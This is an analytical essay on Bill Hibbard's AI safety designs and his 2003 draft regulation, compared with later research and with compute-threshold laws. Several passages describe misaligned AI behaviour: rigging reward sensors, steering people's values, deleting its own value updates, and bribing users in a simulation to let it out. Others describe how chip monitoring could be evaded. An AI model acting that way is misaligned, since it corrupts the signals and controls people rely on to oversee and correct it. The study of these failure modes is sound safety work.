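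Hibbard tried the idea on two small artificial worlds. In one, the machine earns a point each time it correctly predicts the setting of a switch that resets at random every four steps. If it watches the switch, it is certain on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.875 points per step. If it uses a delusion box to fake its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. This argument requires the world to stay partly unpredictable, because in a fully predictable world, a machine that had learned the rules would lose nothing by blinding itself. Hibbard thinks the real world is random enough, but he acknowledges that two examples don't prove the point for agents in general.

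### A first stage that only watches

To act safely, the machine needs to know what people value, but Hibbard thought only a powerful machine could learn this accurately. He therefore split the job between two agents. The first, which the book calls π<sub>model</sub>, only searches for a world model. It watches people for a period its designers choose, then reports the model it has found.

An agent that never acts would have trouble learning what actions do. Hibbard therefore gives every person a separate surrogate, an AI of about human ability that talks only with that person. The first-stage agent learns from these conversations. The surrogates don't communicate with one another, so none of them forms the picture of society as a whole that Hibbard thought would make a machine dangerous.

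Hibbard proves that the first-stage agent will report its model honestly. The agent scores programs only by how well they explain a history that is already complete, so nothing in its report can improve the score. It also does not predict how people will use the report. The argument is convincing for the agent as Hibbard defines it. The surrogates are a bigger worry, since the plan assumes billions of safe, human-level AIs before anyone knows how to make AI safe. Assigning each surrogate to one person limits its reach, but it could still manipulate that person.

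In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, Hibbard proposed a more cautious use for the same first stage. Builders would run a proposed AI inside the learned model and explore the future it created, much as people pan and zoom in Google Earth. They would look only after the simulation had finished, and the AI would assign zero utility to anything after that point. Otherwise it might leave a message in the simulated world offering its users a bribe to let it out. Hibbard thought the greatest risk was that the users would be tempted to let the system act for them in the real world.

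### Asking today's people about the future

The second-stage agent, π<sub>act</sub>, acts in the world. It uses what Hibbard calls a three-argument utility function, which separates the time of the events from the time of the people who judge them. In slightly simplified notation:

u(h<sub>m</sub>, h<sub>x</sub>, h′) = Σ<sub>z′</sub> P(z′ | h′, q<sub>m</sub>) · (1/|D|) · Σ<sub>d</sub> f(u<sub>d,x</sub>(h<sub>d,z′</sub>))

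- h<sub>m</sub> is the history from which the machine learned its world model q<sub>m</sub>.
- h<sub>x</sub> is the history that selects the judges, who are people as they were at its end.
- h′ is the history they judge, usually a predicted future, and z′ is a course of events in the model that fits h′.
- D is the list of people, |D| is their number, and d stands for each of them in turn.
- h<sub>d,z′</sub> is the life that person d leads in z′.
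- u<sub>d,x</sub> is the standard by which person d, as they were at the end of h<sub>x</sub>, rates a life from 0 to 1.
- f is the curve that gives extra weight to low ratings.

The acting machine sets h<sub>x</sub> equal to h<sub>m</sub>, so the judges are people as they were when the machine learned its model. Suppose it is choosing between three futures for a town. The ratings are out of 10 to make them easier to read.

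| Future | Rated by the people living in it | Rated by today's people |
|---|---|---|
| Life goes on as it is | 6 | 6 |
| Better clinics and shorter working hours | 7 | 7 |
| Everyone takes a drug that leaves them blissful in bed | 9 | 2 |

A machine would drug the town if it used the first column of ratings and build the clinics if it used the second. Drugging only some of the people wouldn't help the second machine either, because each dose replaces a rating of 6 with a 2. Nor can that machine improve the result by altering the judges, because the judges are people as they were at an earlier time.

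The same test separates help from tampering in many ordinary cases. If Ruth is depressed, she would probably still rate a future in which she recovers above one in which she doesn't, so the machine has a reason to find her a doctor. She would reject the operation that made her content in a single room. Cases are harder when people would refuse a change but later be grateful for it.

To get a rating, the machine runs two copies of its world model, one set in the present and the other in the future. The simulated Ruth of today explores the future through an interactive display and then gives a number. Because the model is random, the machine averages over many possible interviews:

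rating = Σ<sub>z″</sub> P(z″) · w(z″) / Σ<sub>z″</sub> P(z″)

Here z″ is an interview that ends in an answer within the time limit, P(z″) is its probability and w(z″) is the answer. If 60 per cent of interviews end in an answer of 0.2, 30 per cent in an answer of 0.3 and the rest without an answer, the rating is (0.12 + 0.09)/0.9, or about 0.23. Simulated parents or guardians answer for young children.

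The drug example assumes that the tour reveals the drug. The display covers only a short period at the end of the predicted history, so a visitor who met cheerful people chatting on their doorsteps might give that town a 9. Since the machine searches for futures with high ratings, it will tend to find ones that look better on a visit than they are to live in. The simulated visitor in effect replaces the recogniser, so the objection about unfamiliar cases applies to her too.

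Hibbard accepted that picturing a life is less accurate than living it, but he still expected the ratings to steer the machine away from catastrophes. That expectation is reasonable for disasters that anyone would notice on a visit, but the ratings would give little protection against slower or better hidden ones.

The design also requires the machine to watch everyone closely enough to simulate them. Hibbard called this intrusive and said it didn't match his somewhat libertarian instincts. He hoped people would consent to it in exchange for having their values count.

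### Shifting the evidence about values

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, accept Hibbard's argument that a machine that scores states of the world has no reason to fool its own sensors. But they worry that if engineers can't write "make humans happy" as a formula over the internal states of a neural network, the machine has to learn its utility function and may be able to influence what it learns.

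They give the example of a chess machine that is unsure what its owner wants. It assigns a two-in-three chance to her wanting it to avoid losing and a one-in-three chance to her wanting it to lose.

| What the owner wants | Score for a neutral position | Score for a lost game |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid losing (probability 2/3) | 0 | −1 |
| Lose (probability 1/3) | 0 | 1 |

The machine treats the reward it receives as evidence about which row is correct. Suppose it loses on purpose and rigs its reward sensor to show 1. Only the second row gives a 1 for a lost game, so the machine treats it as certain that its owner wanted it to lose. It therefore scores the result as 1, higher than the 0 it would have scored for keeping the position neutral. Its information about the game is still accurate, but the rigged sensor has given it false evidence that losing was right.

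Everitt and Hutter would allow the machine to take an action only if the rewards it would expect afterwards match those predicted by its current beliefs about the goal. Those beliefs give a lost game a one in three chance of earning 1. If the machine rigged the sensor, it would expect a 1 for certain, so the rule excludes rigging. Under the rule, losing has an expected reward of (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 1, or −1/3, and the machine prefers the neutral position. The machine can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing it should.

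They proved the result for a machine that acts once and receives one reward, and left longer sequences for later work. They then tried it in a toy simulation with 20 states. An ordinary reinforcement learner always rigged its sensor to get the maximum reward. Under most settings, the rule left the restricted learner with only options that did not rig the sensor.

Hibbard's first stage avoids this problem because the machine can't act yet. His second stage also avoids it while the machine uses values it has already learned. But once the machine relearns people's values while acting among them, it can influence the behaviour it learns from. For example, it could discourage Ruth from talking about her garden and then conclude that she doesn't care about gardening.

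Everitt and Hutter report a narrower disagreement. They point out that a utility function that scores states of the world could still reward the machine for rigging its sensor, if the function counts the sensor's reading as part of the state. They therefore limit one of their theorems to utility functions that ignore the sensor's condition. Hibbard told them privately that his model-based functions were "different in spirit" from these, and they add that a similar argument seems to work for both.

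They don't give his reasons, but the two arguments differ. In theirs, the machine gains nothing by rigging its sensor, because the sensor's condition drops out of the calculation. In Hibbard's, the machine has a reason to keep its senses clear, because it scores better when it is well informed. It should take more care of its sensors in an unpredictable world, but that reason disappears if the world is predictable. Under both arguments, the machine still has an incentive to shift the evidence about values.

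Later researchers described more generally what a value learner needs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that learning is uninfluenceable if the machine expects to learn the same values whatever it does. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) also defines a weaker property, unriggability, but shows that a machine can sometimes manipulate a learning process that has only this property, even reversing what it learns.

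Hibbard's design with fixed judges comes close to being uninfluenceable, since people's values when the machine starts become facts about the past, which it cannot change. But the builders must get a great deal right in advance. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* warns that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, the machine will almost certainly be able to rig it.

### The cost of keeping today's values

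Hibbard didn't want to keep the same judges forever, because their values would become outdated. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the same choice between fixed and updated values in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores 100.

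An AI that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him to conspiracy theories whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, but one that judges every step by his initial values will leave him alone. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI meets him, though, using his initial values means that it will keep feeding him conspiracy theories and he will never get the chance to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

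Keeping the judges fixed also doesn't remove the machine's incentive to influence people. Suppose today's townspeople give a 7 to a future in which their grandchildren keep the local religion and a 4 to one in which the grandchildren abandon it. The machine can't gain by changing today's ratings, but it can gain by steering the grandchildren toward the religion. Hibbard is right that the machine has no incentive to corrupt its judges, but it still has an incentive to shape everyone else, including the judges' older selves, in whatever way the judges would like.

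People's present values can also rest on mistakes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if he values smoking only because he believes it is nearly harmless. Hibbard's design handles this example fairly well, since the simulated smoker would visit his own future and see that he was ill. The design moves some way towards coherent extrapolated volition, because people judge outcomes after learning more than they know now. However, a visit wouldn't correct a false belief about history or religion that affects how someone rates the future they see.

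Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose values should count when values change. Each one either led the AI to influence people in undesirable ways or made it so cautious that it would do nothing in many situations. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

### A machine that learns how its values change

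Hibbard's answer was to update the model, the list of people and their values at regular intervals. But this creates what he calls an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. Suppose today's people rate project A at 7 and project B at 4, and the machine predicts that next year's people will reverse those ratings. If it updates as planned, it will build B, which scores 4 by today's values. If it deletes the update, it can build A and score 7. A machine that acts on current values therefore has a reason to prevent its own updates.

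In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard had proved that an ideal agent won't choose to change its utility function, because it judges every change by the function it already has. He presented this as good news, since the machine wouldn't rewrite itself to favor delusions, but the same reasoning makes the function hard to update.

The self-modelling agent, which Hibbard adapts to this problem in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* and the 2015 paper, learns from its record instead of planning forward with today's values. It looks back at each action it has taken and calculates how well things turned out afterwards:

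V(i, k) = [Σ<sub>j=i…t</sub> γ<sup>j−i</sup> · u(h<sub>i−1</sub>, h<sub>k</sub>, h<sub>j</sub>)] / (1 − γ<sup>t−i+1</sup>)

- i is the step at which the machine took the action, and t is the present step.
- j runs over the steps from i to t, and h<sub>j</sub> is the history up to step j.
- k selects the judges, who are people as they were at step k.
- u is the three-argument utility function, and h<sub>i−1</sub> is the history before the action, which supplies the world model.
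- γ is the discount factor. The division puts recent actions, which have had less time to show their effects, on the same scale as older ones.

The normal score for an action is V(i, i−1), which is judged by people as they were just before the action. The machine learns to predict these scores from its actions and chooses the action with the highest predicted score. Because the record contains judges whose values change over time, the machine also learns the updating procedure. Hibbard argues that this gives it less reason to delete the updates.

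The framework also helps the machine judge whether more computing power is worth having, just as programmers can predict how much better a chess program will play if it searches deeper. Hibbard would first impose some upgrades and damage on the machine so that it could learn their effects before it was free to choose.

However, letting the judges change brings back the incentive to change them. Hibbard therefore adds a filter based on his measure of how much of a gain comes from altering people:

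δ(i, n) = V(i, n) − V(i, i−1)

Here n is a step at or after the action, and δ is positive if people have become easier to please. In the drugged town, δ is 9 − 2 = 7, ignoring a scaling factor that depends on γ. Hibbard offers three possible conditions, and an action that fails the chosen one scores 0. The table shows the results of each condition for two actions, each with three later values of δ.

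| Condition for passing | δ of −3, −3, 5 | δ of 5, −1, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| δ is never positive | Fails | Fails |
| The sum of δ is not positive | Passes (−1) | Fails (2) |
| The sum of δ, weighted 1, 2, 3 by time, is not positive | Fails (6) | Passes (−3) |

Of the looser conditions, the second still passes an action that leaves people much easier to please at the end, and the third still passes one that made them much easier to please at the start. But the strict condition would reject almost every action. If δ were equally likely to be positive or negative at each of ten later steps, independently of the others, only about one action in a thousand would pass.

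The filter also compares people before and after an action without establishing whether the action changed them. If people become more contented for an unrelated reason, earlier actions can fail the filter. It can also penalise treatment for depression, because Ruth rates the same events more highly after she recovers. The fixed judges could have approved the treatment, so this repair gives up much of what made the 2012 design attractive.

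The filter also works only if the machine generalises correctly. It gives zeros to past actions that altered people, and the machine has to recognise that a new way of altering people belongs with them. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that it would, and suggested estimating the probability instead. In the book, he lists eight components of the whole proposal and says that anything so complex "is likely to contain errors".

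### The comparison with Stuart Russell

In October 2019 Hibbard called Russell's new book, *Human Compatible*, "a form of vindication". Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Hibbard matched each principle to his paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, which he said people had largely forgotten.

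Hibbard and Russell both imagine a machine that models the preferences of billions of people, each separately. Russell suggests that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer, which is close to Hibbard's simulated visits. Both also warn against using AI to engineer people's preferences. Hibbard conceded that his paper should have cited research on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what someone wants from what they do.

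Hibbard's and Russell's designs differ more over uncertainty than Hibbard's comparison suggests. Hibbard's machine starts with no information about preferences, but in its second stage it acts on the single most probable world model. Suppose one model has a 60 per cent chance of being right and a rival has 40 per cent, and a plan gains 1 under the first and loses 10 under the second. A machine that uses only the first model will go ahead, while one that uses both will calculate an expected loss of 3.4 (0.6 − 4) and reject the plan. Hibbard's chosen model is probabilistic, so it can include some uncertainty about what each person wants, but the machine discards the rival models. Russell wants the machine to stay uncertain while it acts, because that gives it a reason to ask people and to let them switch it off.

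In the end, Hibbard couldn't say how people today would value futures in which their values had changed. His design needs an answer because values will change in nearly every long-term future. The machine will keep values fixed if people dislike the thought of their descendants disagreeing with them, and it will have more freedom to change them if people don't mind.

### People who are still learning what they want

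Recent work makes the first stage look harder than Hibbard expected. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, point out that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes people are already nearly optimal at getting what they want. But if Ruth burns dinner while learning to cook, that isn't evidence that she likes burnt food. The paper studies an observer that watches a learner improve. It proves that some methods can recover the learner's goal under certain assumptions about how the learner improves, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. The observer only watches, as in Hibbard's first stage, so the results don't cover a machine that also influences the learner.

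They also assume that there is a fixed goal for the learner to discover. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that preferences drift constantly and that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not account for this. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further and argue that people form many of their preferences through interaction, including with whoever is asking about them. For example, people are more willing to accept a medical treatment when a doctor gives the chance of survival than when she gives the equivalent chance of death.

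This complicates Hibbard's interviews, because the simulated Ruth's rating would depend partly on how the machine worded the question and what it showed her first. If the builders set the wording in advance, the machine would have less room to manipulate her, but the builders would then influence her answer themselves.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that engineers should stop looking for a fixed target and instead govern how AI systems change people's preferences over time. They want these to be coherent, well-informed changes that involve no manipulation and that people endorse on reflection. This would let a machine help Ruth recover from depression or discover that she likes Italian after all. Their approach is less precise than Hibbard's equations, and someone would still have to decide what counts as manipulation.

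## The 2003 draft regulation and its enforcement

Hibbard called in 2001 for a law requiring his design, but he didn't draft one until Yudkowsky challenged him on SL4 on 26 May 2003 to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". Yudkowsky added that nobody who wanted to regulate AI had yet managed to do so. Hibbard posted an answer three days later. He warned that he had no practical experience of politics, security or law enforcement, so professionals would have to refine his ideas. He argued for regulation because he saw a high chance of unsafe AI without it, but he didn't claim to know how best to regulate.

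### The wording of the rule

The one-sentence rule requires any artifact that implements "learning" and can perform at least N mathematical operations a second to have "human happiness" as its "only initial reinforcement value". Hibbard defined learning as change over time in a system's responses to inputs. He defined human happiness as the output of a recogniser, like the one in his column, that "human behavior experts" would train on faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky immediately objected that mannequins would satisfy this definition of happiness.

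Hibbard's guess for N, based on various experts' opinions, was 10<sup>15</sup>. He wanted N high enough to exclude unintelligent applications such as weather forecasting, and low enough to cover any machine significantly more intelligent than a person. Most weather models don't learn, so the rule would not cover them anyway. Owners of "mundane" learning programs that needed more speed could apply for case-by-case exemptions, and inspectors would check how they used the programs. Disputes would go to court, where judges would hear lawyers and expert witnesses. He expected a real regulation to be much longer.

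Hibbard's definition of learning covers many programs that aren't intelligent. A spam filter meets it because the filter changes its responses over time as it adjusts to new kinds of junk mail. The rule also depends on the speed an artifact is capable of rather than the speed it uses, so a small filter on a fast computer would need either a happiness reward or an exemption. Hibbard introduced N so that officials could identify dangerous machines by measuring speed. But to grant an exemption, they would have to judge whether a program could ever become intelligent, which they can't determine from its speed.

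The word "initial" leaves a gap, because a company could start its machine on human happiness, switch it to profit the next day, and still comply with the rule as written. Hibbard probably chose the word because he expected a machine to build richer values on top of its first one as it learned. Deleting it would close the gap, but a court would then have to decide whether the values a machine develops for itself count as additional ones.

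Read strictly, the word "only" in the rule excludes Hibbard's own 2004 machine, which has a separate reward for accurate predictions. His definition of learning also includes supervised learning, so anyone who trained a recogniser on a computer faster than N would need a happiness reward before any recogniser existed to supply it. In 2003 the builder could have avoided this problem by using a slower computer.

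A competent lawyer could repair most of these drafting faults. The decision to write one particular design into law would be harder to repair. If Congress had passed the rule in 2003, every powerful learning machine in the country would have been required to have the error Hibbard admitted in 2012, until Congress amended the law.

### A chatbot under the rule

Hibbard wrote his rule for a machine that learns all its behaviour from one reward. Developers build today's chatbots in stages, and the rule fits each stage differently.

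| Stage | What the system learns from | Under the 2003 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text | How well it predicts the next word | Breaks the rule if prediction counts as a reinforcement value |
| Tuning with rewards | Ratings, correct answers, safety checks | Breaks the rule, since happiness isn't the only reward |
| Use by the public | Usually nothing, as its internal numbers stay fixed | Perhaps outside the rule, since it has stopped learning |

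A developer's lawyer would argue that predicting text isn't reinforcement, because the network doesn't try out behaviour and receive a reward. If the court agreed, the chatbot's initial reinforcement value would be whatever came first in the tuning stage. A company could then comply by using only a happiness recogniser to tune its chatbot. But the rule would govern only the later, smaller part of training, after the chatbot had already picked up most of its knowledge and many habits from text that people wrote for all sorts of purposes.

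At the last stage, after release, a chatbot's answers depend on what the user said earlier in the conversation, and some products keep notes on a user between conversations. Hibbard's court would have to decide whether this counts as responses that change over time. If the court decided it doesn't, a company could run unlimited copies of a finished chatbot without any happiness reward and talk to billions of people at once, which is what Hibbard most feared.

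### What 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second means now

Hibbard linked to a computing facility as an example of the kind of place where he expected machine intelligence to appear. It ran at 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, which is 1/25 of N, the threshold in his rule. He also wanted to restrict individual chips above N/M, where M is 1,000 or 10,000, which puts the chip limit at 10<sup>12</sup> or 10<sup>11</sup>. The table uses the higher limit and manufacturers' stated speeds.

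| Machine | Operations a second | Multiple of the 10<sup>12</sup> chip limit | Multiple of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 games console (2000) | 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 0.006 | 0.000006 |
| AI processor in an iPhone 15 Pro (2023) | 3.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 35 | 0.035 |
| Nvidia H100 accelerator (2022) | 1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1,000 | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 accelerator (2024) | 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2,250 | 2.25 |

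An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, and Nvidia has sold millions of them. A single Nvidia H100 accelerator roughly equals N, so the rule would now cover hospitals, banks and university departments that train ordinary software, and each would need an exemption. The phone is below N, but it is 35 times the chip limit, or 350 times if M is 10,000. Twenty-nine such phones add up to N.

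The answer also depends on what counts as an operation, which Hibbard didn't specify. The accelerator figures are for operations on 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for training neural networks. Scientists usually measure supercomputers by operations on 64-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> of these a second, roughly one-fifteenth of N, so a manufacturer would prefer this measure.

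None of this discredits the idea of a threshold. Hibbard called his figure a guess. One of his "wild cards", the surprises that might upset the plan, was that Novamente, an AI project, might reach human-level intelligence with only 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second. He accepted that the strategy would have to adapt, but a fixed N in a statute would have become unworkable within about 20 years because chips got faster.

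### Counting speed or counting training

Legislators have since adopted thresholds too, but they count the total computation used to train a model. *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, available on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The July 2026 regulation amending the Act, which CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) explains, kept this figure. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same figure in almost the same words. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*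 (2026), the governor signed the final version in March and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Hibbard's rule would cover far more systems than existing laws do. A machine running at exactly N for a year (about 31.5 million seconds) would perform about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. At that rate, it would need about 317 years to reach the European threshold and 3,170 years to reach the American ones. A developer who wanted to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days would need an average of 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, or 1,300 times N. This would take about 1,400 B200s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, and reaching 10<sup>26</sup> in the same time would take about 14,000.

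A speed limit applies before training begins, and an inspector can check it by counting chips. But a developer could run just below N for years and still do a large amount of training. A limit on total training prevents this, though regulators mostly have to rely on the developer's own records to enforce it.

A training total, however, doesn't measure how widely a company uses the finished model. A chatbot with 100 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce each token, a word or piece of a word. At N operations a second, it can produce at most 5,000 tokens a second, enough for 500 conversations at a comfortable reading speed. A machine that talked to a billion people at once would have to be two million times faster. Measuring speed therefore addresses Hibbard's worry about such machines better than measuring total training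 does, but his N was far too low for that purpose.

Both the EU and California have procedures for updating their rules. The European Commission can change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to revise the definitions. Hibbard's draft has no such procedure, although he would probably have welcomed one.

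The two differ more in what they require above the threshold. Hibbard's rule prescribes what the machine must be rewarded for, while California's law doesn't dictate any model's goal. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but they choose their own safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, presents this approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules, and reports that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The law requires much less of developers than Hibbard's rule did. But if a favoured safeguard turns out to be a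 mistake, as Hibbard's did, companies can drop it without waiting for a new law.

### A government monopoly, or licences and inspectors

Hibbard called enforcement "a hard problem", but he took some comfort that people would only have to keep it up until the singularity, when superintelligent machines take over the development of technology. After that, the machines would handle enforcement, and he hoped they would be safe. The comfort is limited, because inspectors who overlooked one badly built machine before the singularity might have no chance to correct the mistake.

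Hibbard described two plans from what he saw as a range of possibilities. Under the strict one, only the government could develop learning machines faster than N, unless the machines were exempt as mundane. The model was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Contractors could take part, and several designs could compete, as the bombs Fat Man and Little Boy had done. The National Academies of engineering and science would oversee reviews of every design. He wanted the project to have enormous resources, partly so that talented designers would prefer it to an illegal project.

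The monopoly fits badly with Hibbard's earlier warning that a government would give its machine political and military aims, because the plan would make the government the only owner. The reviews and the happiness rule are supposed to prevent such aims, but the government would be enforcing the rule against itself. He answered that an aggressive public movement would have to keep control of the government.

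The less strict plan adds licences for private projects. Inspectors would work within each licensed project's design team, and the designers would have to convince them that the machine complied. This burden of proof makes sense because the designers would understand the system better than the inspectors would.

An inspector could easily read the training code to see which signals feed into the reward, and record a digital fingerprint of the software so that the company couldn't secretly replace it later. The recogniser would be harder to check, because a neural network stores what it has learned as billions of numbers and she can't look up its definition of happiness. She would have to test it. If it labelled 10,000 new recordings correctly, a standard statistical rule of thumb would let her be 95 per cent confident that it makes fewer than 3 errors in 10,000 on recordings of the same kind.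 At about that rate, a machine that judged a million moments a day could still get 300 of them wrong.

A correct reward doesn't guarantee the right motive either. If Ruth was always happiest during training when the house was quiet, the machine could have learned to keep the house quiet rather than to make her happy, and it would still pass every check of its reward. The inspector would discover the difference only if she tested the machine on a day when Ruth wanted company. So she could verify that a company had installed the required reward, but not that the machine would keep serving Ruth's happiness in new situations. If she insisted on proof of that, she would have to refuse every licence; otherwise, she would end up accepting good test results instead.

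US lawmakers have nevertheless revived the idea of inspectors inside the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

- The draft SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators in AI companies, where they would test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards.
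- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent organisations to do the checking.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Hibbard's second plan, but its evaluators would measure what a model can do and whether it meets a safety standard, which is easier than establishing what it values. Hibbard's draft specifies no penalties, while the act would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

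The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or limit the inputs used to develop them. A cap on inputs could work much like Hibbard's N, except that officials could adjust it as they learned more. But most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given the pace of AI.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar case for resident examiners, citing federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff inside contractors' factories to watch weapons being made. These are better models for Hibbard's inspectors than the Manhattan Project, because they show that the state can keep people inside private firms for decades. But inspectors of superintelligent machines would lack the experience that tells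 bank examiners and weapons inspectors roughly what a sound bank or missile looks like.

Some outside checking has begun without a new federal law. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

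### Chips that switch themselves off

To find projects that inspectors don't know about, Hibbard proposed watching the supply of chips, since almost anyone can buy a chip but very few companies can make one. He would adapt an idea from the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry group whose security hardware some people hoped to put in every chip to protect copyright. Hibbard had written an article opposing that plan.

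His version would go into every chip faster than N/M. The chip would detect when it was working in a large cluster on a "tightly coupled" problem, meaning one in which the chips must constantly exchange results, and it would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Training a large neural network is usually tightly coupled, but rendering a film isn't, because each chip can draw its own frame. The test could therefore have distinguished an AI laboratory from an animation studio fairly well.

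A detector built into chips to detect constant traffic between them would be easier to evade now. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, trained language models on eight groups of chips that exchanged results 500 times less often than usual, with no loss of quality. The detector might pick up very little traffic between such groups. Designers could make it more sensitive, but it would then shut down more legitimate work.

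Hibbard also suggested banning open sales of chips above the limit, so that only certified and inspected server centres could buy them. He thought people needed local computing power mainly for pictures and sound, and that 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second would be plenty. Companies were already moving most other computing to central sites, so he expected the ban to cause only modest distortion. With today's phones, the ban would cause a great deal of distortion unless officials raised the limit.

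Raising it wouldn't deal with large numbers of slow chips. Another of Hibbard's wild cards was Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hiring brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan. On paper, a million consoles come to about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, six times N. Each console is far below even the lower chip limit, so it would contain no detector and anybody could buy it. But wiring a million consoles together would be very inefficient, and somebody would probably notice an order that large.

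Governments have taken up chip control, but mainly to keep chips from foreign rivals. In October 2023 the United States tightened its export rules, requiring a licence to send chips to China if they perform more than about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That threshold is 300 times Hibbard's chip limit, and the rules don't restrict domestic buyers. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a means of verifying their location. This is closer to Hibbard's hardware, but verifying a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing or whether an inspector has approved the work.

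Export licences also do little once a chip has reached a dishonest buyer. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed, and he said he had been unaware of it. Under Hibbard's scheme, diverted chips would stop working in any large cluster that lacked a certificate. But whoever issued the certificates, or stole the means of issuing them, could also shut down other people's data centres.

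### Informers and treaties

An illegal project would need expert designers as well as chips. Hibbard thought it would be very hard to carry out such an ambitious project without many people knowing. Police could recruit informers among those people, since members of outlaw communities take bribes, fall out and turn each other in. This would work only if the police were neither corrupt nor lazy, which was another reason he wanted public pressure behind enforcement.

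Californian law now relies on employees to report dangers at companies that develop the most powerful models. From 2027, the state's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of their reports each year. These informers work openly for legal companies, and they may report because they are worried rather than because of a bribe or a feud. The government should therefore learn more from them about companies it already regulates than about a secret laboratory.

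Hibbard also proposed international treaties like those that control certain weapons. They would prohibit military use of learning machines above N and set up bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to coordinate regulation and inspection. The comparison with nuclear inspection works reasonably well for chips, which come from a few factories and which inspectors could count much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. It doesn't work for trained models because, unlike uranium, they can be copied onto another computer very quickly, so an inspector's count of the copies might be wrong within a day.

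### Reading emotions under European law

Hibbard's rule would require every fast-learning machine to judge people's feelings from their faces and voices. But since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to the law firm Freshfields, the ban aims to protect people from intrusion and discrimination where employers or schools have power over them, and official guidelines include happiness among the emotions covered.

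Elsewhere the practice is legal but regulated. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the Act treats other emotion recognition systems as high-risk. The Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that infer feelings or intentions from biometric data, such as a recording of a face. A machine could therefore infer Ruth's feelings from her face at home if its maker met the extra requirements, but not in her Italian class at a college. A chatbot that guessed her mood from typed messages would fall outside this definition, because typed words aren't biometric data.

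In a European factory, the two laws would conflict. Hibbard's rule would require the machine's only initial reward to be the happiness of the people around it, but the AI Act would forbid it to find out how happy the workers were. The owner might argue that the safety exception applies because the recogniser keeps the AI itself safe, but a judge could easily decide that the exception covers only direct dangers to the workers.

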